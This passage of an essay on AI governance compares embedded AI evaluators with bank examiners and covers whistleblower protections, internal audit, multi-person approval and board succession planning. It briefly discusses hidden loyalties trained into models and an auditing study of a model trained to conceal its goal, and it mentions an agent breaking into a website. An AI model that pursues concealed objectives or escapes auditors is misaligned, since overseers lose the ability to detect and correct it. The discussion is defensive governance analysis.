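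METR showed that it will publish criticism when it released a review in May 2026 finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). But neither that review nor the later ones could compel Anthropic to change anything. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

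### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station at the largest banks. Both groups work inside the organisation they assess, but their legal positions are very different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Company's voluntary commitment | Agreements for four months and six weeks | Federal law |
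| Access | Close to an employee's | What OpenAI agrees to | The bank's books and records |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions in preset categories | Yes, with broader restrictions | Findings normally confidential |
| Power to order changes | None | None | Their agency can fine the bank, restrict it or remove its officers |

A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company could revoke any authority METR had. This remains true, since no law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. Expelling the team after a critical report would bring bad press, but a leader might accept a week of that to avoid something worse. METR's only real leverage is publicity, which bank examiners can do without because the law supports them.

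Examiners with legal powers can still become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

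Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings in 2014. The recordings showed that supervisors had doubts about a Goldman deal but were reluctant to press the bank. Segarra believed that the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

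These accounts show that capture can happen but not how common it is. Statistical evidence is more encouraging. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares banks that received extra supervisory attention because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measures the effect of closer supervision in general, not of putting examiners' desks inside the bank.

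Examiners can also find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they knew. An AI evaluator who can only publish findings has even less power to make a company fix a problem.

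Bank regulators try to keep examiners from getting too close to banks by moving lead examiners to another bank every few years and making senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Such rules are harder to apply in AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills and many know one another. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it faced the independence rules for accountants. Rules that strict might also exclude most of the people who understand the models.

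### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee may know about a danger that no evaluator has thought to look for. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that they had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

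Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, although Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

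California's SB 53 partly fills this gap, and a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the most serious safety risks | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Employees and contractors |
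| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |

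SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and report the concerns to its directors and officers at least quarterly. If a concern involves misconduct by a director or officer, that person does not receive the report. A chief executive therefore cannot lawfully keep such a complaint from the board. OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2023 and depended on a few senior people who chose to come forward.

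However, the law defines protected employees narrowly. An engineer who finds a problem outside their own job may not qualify, although other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects far more people, but it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. It is also unclear how much European law can help an employee in San Francisco.

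A leader can get round these laws without punishing anyone, for example by dividing a project among small teams so that few people know enough to complain. Automation could have the same effect, so Forethought's researchers suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. The alerts would have to go to people whom the leader could not dismiss or lock out.

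### Auditors who work for the board

An internal audit team looks for problems as part of its job, whereas whistleblowing depends on someone being brave enough to start it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes that such a team check whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board instead of to senior managers. The team would check the work of both the managers who build products and the staff who manage risk. Schuett also suggests that it could receive complaints from whistleblowers.

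The fraud at the telephone company WorldCom shows why the reporting line matters. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, began examining suspicious accounting entries. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, one of her bosses, asked her to postpone the audit. She continued, took her findings to the chair of the board's audit committee, and helped expose $3.8 billion in false accounting. The board dismissed Sullivan within weeks. If she could have reached the directors only through him, they might have learned of the fraud much later.

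Accounting is easier to audit than AI safety because auditors can compare entries with established rules. Schuett admits that internal audit would slow the company down, that its value depends on the auditors' skill, and that senior managers could capture it. A chief executive can quietly weaken the audit team by cutting its budget or promoting its best people into other jobs. The board can make capture harder by setting the team's budget itself and deciding the pay and dismissal of the head of audit.

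### Actions that need more than one person

The safeguards described so far let an overseer see what a leader is doing. Rules that require several people to approve a sensitive action can stop the leader from taking it alone. An AI company could require such approval for copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or switching off its safety restrictions. Forethought also recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code.

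The details of such a rule matter a great deal. Suppose that each of ten senior employees has a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper request, independently of the others. If the rule requires approval from two named employees, the leader succeeds 4% of the time. If any two of the ten will do, the leader can ask each in turn and succeeds 62% of the time:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

A leader who can choose the two named employees may find it even easier to get their approval, so control over appointments can defeat shared approval just as it can defeat a board. An approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, perhaps someone from the audit team or the board's own staff, would be much harder to get round. Any employee who refuses should also be able to report the request, so that the leader risks exposure by asking.

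The rules must bind senior executives too. Forethought considers them the greatest threat when it comes to hidden loyalties, whereas most security systems treat outsiders and junior staff as the main danger. A company could require everyone, including the chief executive, to use its strongest models through a system that records each request. It could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. It can reveal later tampering, but not a hidden loyalty that somebody trained into the model beforehand.

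Audits for hidden loyalties try to find that kind of flaw. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal it would not openly admit, and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This is a good reason to give auditors deep access, though the teams knew they were looking for something. A plotter with access to a company's best AI systems might also hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid this goal.

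Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the resistance that leaders meet from human staff. A model that refused to help anyone evade security or build a hidden loyalty into an AI system would refuse even a chief executive. But too many refusals would disrupt ordinary work and give a leader a good excuse to remove the restriction.

Sharing strong models more widely is meant to stop a few people from having abilities that nobody else can match. Staff and auditors could use a company's best research model to search for hidden loyalties, and directors could use its best model for strategic advice to prepare for a dispute. But some abilities are dangerous if many people have them, so Forethought would give tools for finding software vulnerabilities first to people who protect important systems, and would keep military tools under the supervision of several government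 bodies.

### Removing the safeguards one at a time

Forethought's researchers concede that "a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations" while seizing power. This is a serious weakness in safeguards meant to constrain a chief executive. They answer that some safeguards would depend on outsiders. If a government's contract with an AI company limited how the company's models could be used, neither side could change those terms alone. Removing a safeguard that other powerful people value would also provoke resistance, and a leader would find it harder to attack a security measure as a waste of time if it barely slowed researchers down.

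They also argue that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A rule that a determined plotter could defeat in six months might still deter someone who would never plot to take power. This seems plausible, but it is less reassuring about a leader who removes safeguards for innocent reasons, such as speed, and only later discovers how much power that has created.

Boards and regulators could respond by watching for the removal of these controls. A company might have to tell its board, an embedded evaluator and a regulator at least thirty days before weakening any of them. The leader could still argue for the change, but the old controls would stay in place in the meantime.

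### What a board can prepare

None of these measures would stop employees from following a dismissed leader to another company. To reduce that risk, directors need a successor who has agreed to take the job and is willing to defend their decision. McDonald's had one in November 2019, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee, which broke company policy. The board announced the reason and named his successor, Chris Kempczinski, at the same time. Easterbrook did not return, but the board also faced no rival offering to hire his whole staff. The following year, an anonymous tip led the company to evidence of his relationships with other employees, and it later recovered severance worth $105 million from him.

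OpenAI's directors feared that preparing openly would warn Altman, but a board can do much of the preparation without revealing any distrust. Every company needs a plan in case its chief executive dies or falls seriously ill, and directors can discuss it every year with the chief executive's knowledge. The plan can name a successor for the first day and list who controls the computer systems and who will call the main investors and suppliers. If the board later decides to dismiss the chief executive, it only has to adapt the plan.

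Directors also need lawyers who do not report to the chief executive. The general counsel usually does, and may find it hard to advise on removing their own boss. An independent law firm can check in advance who may call a meeting, how many votes a dismissal needs and who can remove the directors. The last check would have been useful at Lightcone, where the directors did not know that Habryka could probably remove them.

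Directors would learn how employees feel before a crisis if they met senior staff regularly without the chief executive. A board should also be able to email all employees directly. OpenAI's directors said little about why they had fired Altman, and his supporters filled the silence. Directors can avoid this by writing down their reasons, with evidence, before they vote. If the reasons would identify people who complained in confidence, a law firm can prepare a version that protects them. If the directors cannot write a version that would persuade a sceptical employee, they may need more evidence or be making a mistake.

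Preparation can also fail, because a chief executive can drive away an obvious heir or persuade the directors that planning is a distraction. Even a fully prepared board could not have matched Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff. But in the coordination game, employees leave when they expect their colleagues to leave, and a credible successor with a clear explanation gives them a reason to expect their colleagues to stay.

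### Slower decisions, more leaks and unaccountable overseers

Every extra approval takes time and can block good decisions along with bad ones. If three people must agree, and each is available and willing to approve a sensible request 95% of the time, about one in seven sensible requests will fail at the first attempt. Companies can limit the damage by requiring several people to start something dangerous but only one to stop it. For example, an engineer who sees an agent breaking into a website at night should be able to shut it down without first waking two executives.

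Wider access also makes leaks more likely. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may see secrets at each company that the other would want. An earlier METR project, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), let the four participating companies approve which non-public information it could disclose. That protects trade secrets, but it also lets a company hold back facts for other reasons. Whistleblower laws reduce the risk of leaks by directing most disclosures to officials instead of the press.

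The most difficult problem is that the new overseers may answer to almost nobody. Voters did not choose METR, and the public cannot dismiss it. Other people bear the consequences if its staff wrongly declare a model safe, and the company's employees and customers bear them if the staff raise a false alarm. Legal powers would make an evaluator more effective, but they would also make its mistakes more harmful. A partial remedy would be to give the same evidence to two evaluators who do not know each other's conclusions. If they disagreed, directors and regulators would learn how much the answer depended on which evaluator the company had chosen.
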